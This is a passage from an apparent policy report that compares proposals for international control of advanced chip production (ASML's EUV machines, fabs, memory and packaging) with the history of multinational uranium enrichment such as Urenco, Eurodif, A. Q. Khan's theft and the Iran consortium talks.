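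Membership of this partnership helped decide who would sell the machines. Hacker recounts that it kept out Canon and Nikon, then ASML's main rivals, because many Americans feared Japanese competition. It admitted ASML in return for promises to open an American research centre and buy American components. Members received full ownership of the resulting patents and know-how, whereas such partnerships usually grant only a shared licence. In 2001, ASML bought the only other established equipment maker in the group.

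ASML still needed almost two more decades, and by some estimates the industry had spent over $20 billion on EUV by 2014. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 percent of the company to help pay for development, and TSMC's engineers later worked with ASML's to make the machines reliable enough for a fab. Nikon, which had put its effort into a different light source that failed, wrote in its 2013 annual report that its own EUV work had not gone to plan. The first products with EUV-made chips reached consumers in 2019. The monopoly therefore rests on a difficult technology, an American decision about whom to admit, and customers' decision to finance one supplier.

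ASML is mainly an assembler of other companies' parts. VerWey counts about 5,000 suppliers and 100,000 parts, and cites a report that ASML makes only 15 percent of the machine itself. Some of the parts have no second source:

- Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany makes the mirrors. An analysis on longform.social identifies it as the sole supplier of optics for ASML's lithography machines. ASML owns 24.9 percent of it.
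- Trumpf, also German, makes the high-power lasers that hit the tin. Its vice chairman has called the two firms a "virtually merged company", according to Hacker.
- Cymer, an American company, developed the light source. ASML bought it for $2.5 billion and so brought this part of the work in-house.

VerWey lists only two suppliers of the blank plates from which EUV masks are made, the Japanese companies AGC and Hoya. A fab cannot run an EUV machine without these plates, though they are not part of the machine.

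Output is growing fast. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of which were High-NA. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to add 30 percent to that capacity in 2027 and is looking into adding another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. Tom's Hardware reports that the company now expects even this to fall short of demand.

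Published prices for an EUV machine vary widely, from "more than $120 million" in Hacker's article to the $350 million VerWey gives for 2023, which is closer to the price of a High-NA machine. Sales figures are a better guide. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV system sales in 2025 at €11.6 billion, or €242 million for each of the 48 machines. The 17 machines ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026 brought in €4.1 billion, almost the same average.

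### Five steps an authority could take over

The table's times for replicating a fab, memory production or packaging are rough judgements. They assume a capable company or state that can buy the necessary equipment, and would be longer for one that cannot.

| Step | Producers | Time to replicate | Ordinary commerce caught | Can accelerators be made without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabs | Three, with TSMC dominant | About 3 to 5 years to build a fab and reach a good yield | Very high: processors for phones, computers and servers | Yes, in older fabs, but they are slower and use more power |
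| EUV machine production | One, ASML | Probably more than 10 years | Very high, but indirectly: all leading-edge logic and much new memory | Yes, with DUV multi-patterning, at higher cost |
| EUV optics | One, Zeiss | Probably as long as for the whole machine | The same as for EUV machines | The same as for EUV machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three large ones: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | A few years for an existing memory maker | Low for the finished stacks, high for the fabs behind them | Yes, with ordinary memory, at a large cost in speed |
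| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominant; Intel, Samsung and specialist packaging firms also active | Perhaps 2 to 4 years | Moderate: mostly accelerators and other high-end processors | Yes, but without the usual high-bandwidth memory |

The evidence is best for EUV. The Korea Herald reported in April 2026 that China was said to have a prototype. It quoted Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who thought a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine fit for mass production was unlikely within ten years. He said the biggest hurdles included the optics and making the masks, coatings and machine work together. His forecast is for a commercially useful machine, but a state that wanted a few thousand wafers a month for its own purposes could accept one that was slow and often broke down.

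The last column matters most for the proposal, because a reserved stage has to be one that the dangerous product cannot be made without. None of the five fully meets that test. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator of 2020, on a 7-nanometre process that used no EUV. The A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a little under a third of the H100's. On the earlier assumptions of 40 percent utilisation and 100 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 93,000 A100s instead of 29,000 H100-class chips. The Korea Herald also quotes Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, who calls EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nanometres. That applies to making chips at a profit, and a government that sees AI as a national security matter may be willing to pay more. Reserving EUV would therefore make a forbidden programme slower and more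 expensive, but not impossible.

Reserving high-bandwidth memory or packaging would have drawbacks, even though these are the steps closest to the accelerator and few phones or cars contain either. Memory companies make the stacks from the same kind of chips as ordinary memory, in fabs that serve both markets, so taking over those fabs would also affect other industries. Samsung recently ordered about 20 EUV machines for one such plant, at Pyeongtaek. Reserving only the stacking would avoid taking over the fabs, but stacking is easier to copy than the memory chips themselves. Packaging also uses much coarser patterns than the processor does. ASML's machine for advanced packaging, the XT:260, uses ultraviolet light of 365 nanometres, a technology several generations older than EUV. TSMC's lead in packaging comes more from scale and experience than from a machine that nobody else can buy.

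The choice between fabs and EUV machines depends on what the authority wants to control. If it ran the fabs, it could see every design and count every wafer, so it could refuse an order or limit how many accelerators anyone received. But it would also have to run very demanding factories and serve the phone industry. If it built the machines instead, it would have one main product, a few dozen sales a year and one principal assembly site, at Veldhoven in the Netherlands. It could decide who may have a leading-edge fab, but it would not know what the fab made with a machine after delivery.

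Production of EUV lithography machines is the best candidate, judged by how hard it is to replicate and how few sites do it. It makes sense to include the optics, because the machines are useless without them. This step is more like a centrifuge factory than an enrichment plant. An authority that reserved it would still need to inspect or own the fabs to know where the accelerators went.

### Whether few makers means easy control

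In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes the same comparison as Sastry and colleagues. Each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 makers, while many steps of the AI supply chain have one to three companies, so he argues that controls could work. He adds that the large facilities and heavy spending behind advanced AI are hard to hide, and concludes that governance could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies.

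The number of makers depends on how narrowly the product is defined. Only one company makes EUV machines, but at least three make lithography machines of some kind, because Canon and Nikon sell DUV models and Chinese firms make simpler ones. The nuclear list covers broad classes of industrial equipment, such as machine tools and pressure gauges, which many companies make for non-nuclear customers. Comparing these with the narrowest step in chipmaking exaggerates the difference in concentration. The chip supply chain is probably more concentrated, but these counts do not show by how much.

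Having few makers makes an agreement on EUV machines easier to start, because it could begin with the Netherlands (home of ASML), Germany (Zeiss and Trumpf) and the United States (Cymer). It also gives each of those governments a veto.

Whether the control would last depends on why there are so few makers. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, uses data from around 2021 to show that one or two countries dominate many steps in the supply chain. Japan had 88 percent of the market for machines that handle wafers, but the technology is fairly simple and firms in five other countries also made them, so a state cut off from Japanese supplies could probably find or build a substitute. Two Japanese companies had 96 percent of the market for machines that apply the light-sensitive coating for EUV and advanced DUV, which Lin treats as a more important bottleneck. The United States had 96 percent of the market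 for chip-design software, but firms in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe still designed chips, and software is easier to transfer than a 180-tonne machine.

Market share also measures what companies sell, and a state building for itself does not need to sell anything. Pakistan and North Korea both built centrifuge plants without becoming commercial suppliers of enrichment. A more useful measure is how long a determined state would need to make the product itself, at any price. By that standard, EUV machines and their optics are strong candidates for international control, and most of the other concentrated steps are weaker candidates than their market shares suggest.

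An authority that took over production of EUV machines would not control those already in fabs unless the agreement covered them too, although their owners depend on ASML for service and parts. ASML says that about 95 percent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it resells and upgrades old ones. ASML's owners would also want a high price for the company. Hacker puts its market value at more than $400 billion, and ASML's annual report lists nationalisation of assets among the risks to its business.

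### How a treaty could define the leading edge

If the authority is to own or control leading-edge fabs, the treaty has to specify which fabs it covers. It could name a fixed node, such as 5 nanometres and smaller, or a moving one, such as the two newest processes in volume production. Or it could set a limit on the performance of the finished chip, without referring to the factory.

TSMC's accounts show how much the first two would differ in practice. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 23 percent of its wafer revenue from 3-nanometre chips (TSMC 2025), 37 percent from 5-nanometre chips and 14 percent from 7-nanometre chips (AZ Big Media). Nine months later, it had begun selling 2-nanometre chips.

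| Definition | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share, second quarter of 2026 | Covers the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest node only | 23 percent | 3 percent | No |
| Two newest nodes | 60 percent | 33 percent | In 2025, but not in 2026 |
| Fixed at 5 nanometres and smaller | 60 percent | 66 percent | Yes |
| Fixed at 7 nanometres and smaller | 74 percent | 77 percent | Yes |

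A moving definition keeps the authority small and lets older technology be traded normally. But under a rule that covered the two newest nodes, the first sales of 2-nanometre chips would have freed the 5-nanometre generation from control, even though it was then used to make some of the most powerful accelerators in use, and those would have remained just as capable. A moving definition therefore suits a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but it is unsuited to limiting how much computing power anyone can assemble.

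A fixed node avoids this, but it covers more of the economy every year as makers of phones, cars and other goods move to finer processes. A limit based on a fixed node also needs a better definition than the node's name, which a company can change. American export rules of October 2022 dealt with this partly by referring to the shape of the transistor as well as to a node of 16 or 14 nanometres. A treaty could instead cover any fab that uses EUV, which inspectors can check by looking for the machines. This would cover memory plants but miss fabs that reach 7 nanometres or less by DUV multi-patterning, so the treaty would need a second criterion, such as the smallest spacing between lines on the chip.

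A performance limit would restrict accelerators more directly and leave phone processors unaffected. The American rules of October 2023 gave each chip a score, its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, and the main limit was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for the Chinese market. Buyers can make up for a limit on each chip by buying more chips, and nearly 200,000 H20s could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. Designers can also divide a large processor into several small ones, which the 2023 rules tried to prevent by also limiting performance per unit of chip area.

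A performance limit also can't determine which factories the authority should run, since the same fab can make chips above and below the limit. It would probably be more workable for the authority to use a physical definition to identify the fabs it runs, and a performance limit to decide which orders at those fabs need scrutiny. Both would need regular revision. If every revision required a new treaty, the rules would soon be out of date. If the authority could make revisions alone, member states would be letting it decide which of their factories it could take over.

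## What multinational enrichment achieved and where it failed

Several groups of states have shared enrichment, though none has handed it over to an international body as the 1946 plan proposed. European governments have owned enrichment plants together since the 1970s, Russia has sold shares in a centre in Siberia, and the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. These ventures are the best available evidence on how a jointly owned chip industry might work.

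### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

In the 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing gas centrifuges. The United States supplied almost all the West's enriched uranium at the time, and the three governments wanted a European source. A purely German plant would also have alarmed Germany's neighbours. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, recounts that ministers agreed in March 1969 to found a joint company, Urenco. Each country would build a pilot plant, but the German one would be in the Netherlands for political reasons.

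The three governments signed a treaty on 4 March 1970 at Almelo, the Dutch town that became the site of the pilot plant. The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), separates commercial management from political control. Joint companies make the centrifuges, run the plants and sell enrichment, and each government (or a firm it names) has the right to an equal share. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the companies and takes every decision unanimously.

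The committee leaves daily business to the companies. Its main powers concern decisions that could help another state towards a bomb or shift control among the partners:

- sending centrifuge information, licences or equipment outside the three countries
- secrecy rules and security procedures
- safeguards against military use
- the location of major plants
- the ownership of the joint companies

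The companies must carry out any directive the committee issues on these matters. While they were building their first 350 tonnes (350,000 SWU) of annual separative capacity, the committee also had to approve contract clauses with major financial implications. That capacity could in principle have produced about 65 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year.

The treaty also bars each government from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government must first offer any new commercial research programme to the joint companies, and may proceed alone only if they do not accept within four months. Of the enrichment treaties that states have put into practice, this one comes closest to creating a reserved stage. But it covered only the commercial use of one process by three friendly states, and Britain kept its nuclear weapons.

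All three governments promised that nothing from the collaboration would help any state without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to acquire them. They also promised that the joint companies would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. European and, where applicable, IAEA inspectors would check that these promises were kept. After ten years any government could leave on a year's notice, but its duties on weapons, inspection and secrecy would continue until the partners agreed on replacements.

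Urenco's unanimity rule allowed a single cautious member to delay a sale that the other two wanted. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament held up planned deliveries to Brazil because it wanted stricter control over the plutonium that Brazilian reactors would produce, while Britain and Germany were impatient to proceed. Such delays are a nuisance for a business but useful in an arrangement meant to limit the spread of weapons.

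Urenco became one of the world's largest enrichment companies, and no member is known to have used its plants to make weapons. The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* calls it perhaps the most effective long-term consortium. Joint ownership was only part of the reason. West Germany and the Netherlands were also American allies under American nuclear protection, and they had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. Urenco was never tested among governments that expected to fight each other.

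### Plants that keep their technology from the host

Urenco was able to expand abroad without sharing its designs. In 1992, the three governments behind Urenco and the United States signed an agreement in Washington that set terms for a Urenco plant on American soil, according to a later treaty cited by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive. The plant now operates at Eunice, New Mexico. Nephew and Clawson call this a black-box arrangement, in which the host country has an enrichment plant but no access to the technology inside.

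France joined the centrifuge business because the French company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace an old enrichment plant of another type. Under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, in the text published by the UK government, Urenco and Areva would each own half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), a separate firm that develops and manufactures centrifuges. They each run their own enrichment plants with ETC's machines and compete for customers.

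ETC is a closer model than Urenco for an authority that makes EUV machines. It is a jointly owned centrifuge factory whose owners can operate the machines without giving the designs to everyone who works in their plants. Four governments supervise the technology but don't have to manage the sale of enriched uranium.

Sealed equipment delays a determined buyer, perhaps for many years, but does not stop it from developing its own. From the 1990s Russia supplied China with centrifuge plants without sharing the technology, and China later installed centrifuges of its own design. It is unclear how much Chinese engineers learned from the Russian machines, but they at least gained experience running a centrifuge plant, which a buyer of enriched uranium would not get.

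### Eurodif and Iran's stake

Eurodif, founded in 1973, separated ownership from technology even more sharply. Its first members were France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. France alone supplied the technology and ran the plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley. The other members contributed money in return for a right to enriched uranium. This arrangement kept enrichment technology from spreading, and Nephew and Clawson say Eurodif did not create the risks that came with Urenco's shared designs.

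Multinational enrichment did not reliably supply its members with fuel. According to the Washington Institute, Iran took over Sweden's 10 percent share in Eurodif in 1974, lent the company $1 billion and later another $180 million, and was given a contract for enriched uranium, but never received any. After long court battles, France agreed to repay the money but did not finish repaying it until 1991.

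Iran was partly responsible for the breakdown of its contract with Eurodif. The government that took power in the 1979 revolution abandoned much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped payments to Eurodif, then asked for uranium years later, when relations with France had collapsed. Iranian officials nevertheless say that France withheld the fuel under American pressure, and cite the case as proof that Iran needs its own enrichment plants. The Al Habtoor Research Centre (2025) lists the exclusion from Eurodif and the 2009 failure of a deal to fuel a research reactor in Tehran among the experiences that shaped Iran's distrust of foreign supply.

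Whoever was more at fault, Iran's shares did not give it a way to obtain the uranium. The plant was in France, French engineers ran it, and the French government could stop an export. Urenco's three founding members were better protected. Their treaty obliges the joint companies to try to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if this requires new capacity. The companies must accept such an order if a member pays whatever part of the extra cost the companies and the other members will not.

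### How Khan took the centrifuge designs

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco itself, but he visited the plant at Almelo and in 1974 helped translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with design information and the names of companies that made the parts. He then led a programme that was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

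Joint ownership made Khan's theft worse. The partners had pooled their research, so the Dutch subcontractor he worked for had German centrifuge designs as well as Dutch ones, and it had him translate the German ones. Pakistan later built centrifuges based on both. If the three countries had kept separate programmes, Khan would probably have found less to take in Amsterdam.

The breach, however, came from poor security at a supplier. Dutch authorities let a foreign employee of a subcontractor see far more than his job required, and they could have made the same mistake in a purely national programme. National secrecy failed in other cases too, as when Klaus Fuchs passed the plutonium bomb design from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, so it gained nothing from ownership rights. Iraq also obtained Urenco designs around 1990, from German engineers who had worked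 for another Urenco contractor.

The Almelo treaty gave the Joint Committee a veto over every official transfer of centrifuge information, but the veto could not stop A. Q. Khan from taking information out without authorization. The inspectors could not have detected the leak because they only accounted for uranium, and none was missing. Joint ownership did not cause the leak, but it gave a careless supplier access to more secrets.

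### Why the centrifuge made enrichment easier to hide

Khan's theft mattered so much because centrifuges let a state enrich uranium in a much less conspicuous plant. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium hexafluoride against a porous barrier. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs 349 atomic mass units and one containing uranium-238 weighs 352, so the lighter molecules move slightly faster and pass through slightly more often. A single step can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most the square root of 352/349, or 1.0043.

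A plant therefore links many stages in a chain called a cascade. If each stage can separate the gas by a factor α, the number of stages from natural uranium to the product in an idealised plant is roughly

stages = 2 × ln(product ratio / feed ratio) / ln α

The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 0.0072 in natural uranium and 9 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. The natural logarithm of the second ratio divided by the first is 7.1, which gives about 3,300 stages for diffusion. A centrifuge's separation factor depends on its rotor's speed and length, but with a typical factor of 1.3 the same formula gives about 54 stages. Each stage contains many centrifuges side by side, because one machine handles very little gas.

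| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor of one stage | At most 1.0043 | About 1.3, more in some machines |
| Stages from natural uranium to 90 percent | About 3,300 | About 54 |
| Electricity for each SWU | About 2,400 kWh | About 50 kWh |
| Electricity for one significant quantity | 13 million kWh | 0.27 million kWh |
| Power used by the plants at Tricastin | About 3,000 MW for 10.8 million SWU a year | About 43 MW for 7.5 million SWU a year |

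The figures for Tricastin compare the Eurodif diffusion plant, at full output, with the centrifuge plant that replaced it. Three of the four large reactors next to the diffusion plant existed mainly to power it. Even a small diffusion plant is bulky, because every stage needs compressors and cooling. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge filled a U-shaped building about 800 metres long. A centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity a year needs an average of only about 30 kilowatts for the separation itself, less than many supermarkets use. It would need some 5,400 early centrifuges, each with a capacity of about 1 SWU a year.

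A centrifuge plant's small size helps hide it from satellites, and its low power use means it needs few transmission lines and gives off little waste heat. The gas inside a centrifuge is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in and lets little uranium out for inspectors to find. A centrifuge cascade holds so little gas that its operator can change the enrichment level in days or less, whereas a diffusion plant takes months to settle at a new level. The faster change leaves less time to respond when a state breaks the rules.

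Diffusion plants could be hidden. In 1983 Argentina announced that it had built a small one at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, apparently without foreign governments noticing. Centrifuge plants are sometimes discovered. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's underground plant at Fordow, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, in September 2009, before it had begun to operate. But in 2010, at a nuclear site that satellites had watched for years, North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

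The centrifuge therefore made enrichment a weaker candidate for a stage to reserve for an international authority than it had been in 1946. The authority could still own every declared plant, but it could no longer be confident that no others existed. A leading-edge fab today resembles a diffusion plant more than a centrifuge hall, but that will remain true only as long as chip manufacturing stays as demanding as it is now.

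### The expert group of 2005

By the early 2000s the spread of centrifuges had revived interest in international ownership. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) describes the renewed debate as mainly a response to the perceived risk that more countries would acquire the technology to make nuclear fuel. In June 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed a group of experts from 26 countries under Bruno Pellaud, a former chief of the agency's inspectors. The group worked for seven months.

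*Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), usually cited as INFCIRC/640, covered enrichment, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and the storage and disposal of that fuel. It judged each arrangement by two criteria. The first was non-proliferation, which included the risks that technology would leak and that a host country would expel foreign staff and seize a plant. The second was assurance of supply, meaning whether a country that gave up its own plants could depend on getting fuel at a reasonable price.

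The group set out five approaches, from the least to the most ambitious:

1. Strengthen the commercial market through long-term contracts and supply arrangements that governments back.
2. Add international supply guarantees, with the IAEA as guarantor or as manager of a fuel bank.
3. Convert existing national plants voluntarily to multinational ownership.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership, particularly regional ones.
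5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral control, organised by region or continent.

None of these amounts to a reserved stage, because each is voluntary or leaves national plants in operation. The experts considered a binding rule that only multinational bodies could carry out sensitive work. They concluded that this would change the scope of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

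That article was the main reason states without enrichment resisted. The treaty already divided them from the nuclear-weapon states, and they expected a second division, between countries that could make fuel and countries that would have to buy it. Owners of existing plants showed little willingness to give them up. Many governments also suspected that suppliers would use fuel as political leverage, as Iran said France had done. Most countries with reactors could already buy fuel from several competing suppliers, so a guarantee offered them little in return for giving up the option to enrich, which they might want later. Even countries with no plans to enrich uranium objected to giving up that option.

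Governments acted mainly on the ideas that were easier to carry out. Russia founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in 2007 with Kazakhstan, and Ukraine and Armenia later joined. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each held 10 percent, while Russia held the rest and kept the technology to itself. Members get access to enrichment services, much as in Eurodif. Russia also keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, which the IAEA can draw on to supply a country whose usual supply has failed for political reasons.

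The IAEA has its own reserve of up to 90 tonnes at Oskemen in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for the first full load of one large power reactor. The investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, provided $50 million towards it, and governments paid for most of the rest. Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host it, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. A country can buy from the reserve at market prices if its normal supply has failed and it meets its inspection obligations. No country is known to have done so. That may mean the market works well, or that a reserve of one reactor load is too small to influence anyone's plans. Nephew and Clawson observe that the reserve did not persuade Iran to switch off its centrifuges.

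### The proposals for a consortium with Iran

Iran is the hardest test of multinational enrichment because it already has the technology. The physicist Frank von Hippel told the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft that an Iranian negotiator offered in 2005 to share enrichment technology with other Gulf states. Von Hippel and Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, revived the idea of a multinational consortium in 2023.

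The idea of an enrichment consortium with Iran entered formal talks in the spring of 2025. RFE/RL (2025), a broadcaster funded by the United States, reported that Iran had proposed a joint enterprise with representatives of the partner states, and perhaps of the United States, permanently on site. On 31 May American negotiators reportedly proposed their own consortium, but the two sides disagreed about where the enrichment would take place. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Iran welcomed a consortium but would not stop enriching uranium, while American officials strongly opposed Iranian enrichment.

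After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, some supporters argued that a consortium had become more necessary. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* proposed that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hold shares and perhaps send engineers to plants in Iran, which would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. It also reported a suggestion that Iran might make the centrifuges while the enrichment took place in a neutral country or on an Iranian island. The technology would then come from the country that others distrusted, the reverse of Urenco's practice abroad.

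Nephew and Clawson had already argued that any enrichment plant in Iran creates a possible path to a bomb, whoever owns or operates it. A government that decided to build weapons could seize the plant, and foreign staff might become hostages. They concluded that American officials should judge a deal by the number and quality of centrifuges in Iran, as if the consortium did not exist. Hecker and Milani (2025), in *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal*, went further, urging Iran to give up enrichment altogether. They argued that Iran needed the programme only to keep the option of a bomb.

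These objections are strong on seizure, but they understate what foreign staff could do. Engineers who work in a plant every day would probably notice if the operator rearranged the centrifuges. Expelling the engineers would be a clear warning, perhaps months before the plant could produce enough material for a bomb. But a consortium plant would do nothing to stop Iran from building a second plant in secret, which it has the knowledge to do.

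Iran raised the idea of multinational enrichment again in February 2026. According to Iran Watch's *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*, it offered in Geneva to enrich only to 1.5 percent, to pause enrichment for some years, or to enrich through an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran. The United States demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* favoured limited enrichment within a consortium of Gulf states. On 28 February, with more talks planned, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

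Iran and the United States reached a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum, as published in News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026), gave them 60 days to conclude a final deal and left even the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to a mechanism they had not yet agreed on. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* suggested that Iran could use a pause in enrichment to explore regional fuel production. The memorandum soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz.

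The regional consortium remains a proposal. In September, IAEA inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to an Associated Press report (*UN nuclear agency members draft resolution reporting Iran*, Boston 25 News). *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed a Saudi broadcaster's November claim, based on unnamed sources, that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 percent on Iranian soil. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that negotiations had been at an impasse for months and that a Qatari official was still speaking of efforts to revive them on 1 December.

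### What could carry over to chips

States can own a plant together without sharing the technology inside it. Eurodif's shareholders and Urenco's American hosts did not get the designs. A chip authority could give its members shares and a portion of the output while engineers from today's companies kept control of the manufacturing process. Khan's theft suggests that the authority would have to protect its suppliers as carefully as its own plants, which would be a large task for EUV machines because so many companies supply their parts. But the machines are much harder to copy than a centrifuge, so a thief with drawings and a list of suppliers would be further from a working product than Khan was.

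Withholding technology is less useful against a state that already has it. This was the problem with a consortium in Iran, and it would also be the problem with one that included China, which already makes advanced chips with DUV machines. China's membership could still bring inspectors into its fabs and limit what they produce, but the authority could not rely on China lacking the know-how. It would have more influence over equipment that China cannot yet make, such as EUV machines, which is a reason to reach an agreement before China can make them.

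Supply guarantees would need a different form for chips. Reactor fuel is fairly standard and keeps for decades, and a reactor operator usually refuels only every year or two. Accelerators lose much of their value within a few years, and many are made to one customer's design. A stockpile of them would also be dangerous, because its owner could start training AI models with it at once. An authority could instead guarantee each member a share of the wafers its fabs process, similar to the Almelo rule that a member's order must be filled if the member is willing to pay for the extra capacity. The guarantee would need to bind the fab's host government, which could otherwise stop shipments as France did.

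The argument over whether states have a right to the technology would probably come up in any negotiation about chips. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) deny that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states a right to make nuclear fuel, and Article IV does not mention enrichment by name. But Iran has maintained its claim to that right despite sanctions and two rounds of bombing, and exceptions for favoured states make such a claim harder to refuse. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, point out that the American government insisted on zero enrichment in Iran while appearing to tolerate its spread elsewhere.

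No treaty gives states a right to make advanced chips, but international law doesn't forbid them to, so they are already free to build fabs. A chip authority would be asking them to give up that freedom in an industry with far more civilian uses than enrichment. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands accepted such a limit on their commercial centrifuge work, and each received an equal share and a veto in return. Iran had only a tenth of Eurodif and no veto, and a government asked to give up its own fabs would have good reason to refuse such terms.

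## Proposals for controlling chip production, from supplier clubs to shutdown

Private companies own today's leading-edge fabs, and governments have little direct say over them. Proposals to control chip production differ in how much they would change this. Some would create a club of supplier states that sells chips only to countries with acceptable AI rules. Others would let the fabs keep operating under international inspection, and one would shut them down.

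The idea of slowing AI by restricting chip fabs is older than the AI boom. In a 2012 essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen considered how states might delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer. Emulation would need far more computing power than anyone then had, so it depended on the continuation of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That growth required ever more advanced fabs, which are expensive and vulnerable to action by states. Gwern concluded that global regulation of fabs could delay emulation. Most later proposals try to control who gets the chips, and only a few would slow chipmaking itself.

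### Supplier clubs

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a similar bargain for AI, led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own developers of the most capable AI systems to a common safety standard. They would share the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and would keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing away from non-members. Companies would keep ownership of their fabs. At first the club might look much like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War.

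A central organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Its experts would inspect members for compliance, and members would also review one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The club could expel a state that broke the rules, which would cut it off from the latest chips and AI models.

Expulsion is a weaker threat once a state has the chips. O'Keefe warns that a member might collect its share of the benefits and then leave. Of the benefits he lists, a supplier could withdraw subsidised access to a model or to computing capacity in a foreign data centre, but it couldn't switch off ordinary accelerators it had already delivered. The proposal also works best if private companies do most AI development and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe concedes that governments may be lenient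 with their national champions or start AI projects of their own.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a version with a clearer test of membership. An International AI Agency would set standards and judge whether each country's regulation met them. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, the parties would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries whose regulation met them. Belfield takes this condition from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material and processing equipment conditional on safeguards.

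The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry follows it from the fab to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. The registry records who is responsible for each chip, so that if one goes missing the last holder has to answer for it. Auditors make random checks on suppliers, from fabs to data centres.
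3. Makers build controls into the chip. For example, a small extra processor could slow the chip or stop it unless it regularly received a signed certificate.
4. The parties stop selling advanced chips to states that do not take part in the agency.

Belfield stresses that the rule would be narrow, citing an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. Counting chips understates their share of production, because an accelerator's processor can have about eight times the area of a phone's. The estimate also dates from 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI spending. Still, a rule on finished chips would exempt nearly all phone and laptop processors, which no rule about who may run a fab could do.

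The penalty under the Secure Chips Agreement is the loss of future chips. Belfield argues that this is serious because each generation of chips is out of date within months or years, which makes them hard to stockpile. It would be serious for a company that has to match its competitors, but a government that wanted one particular dangerous capability could keep using the accelerators it already had.

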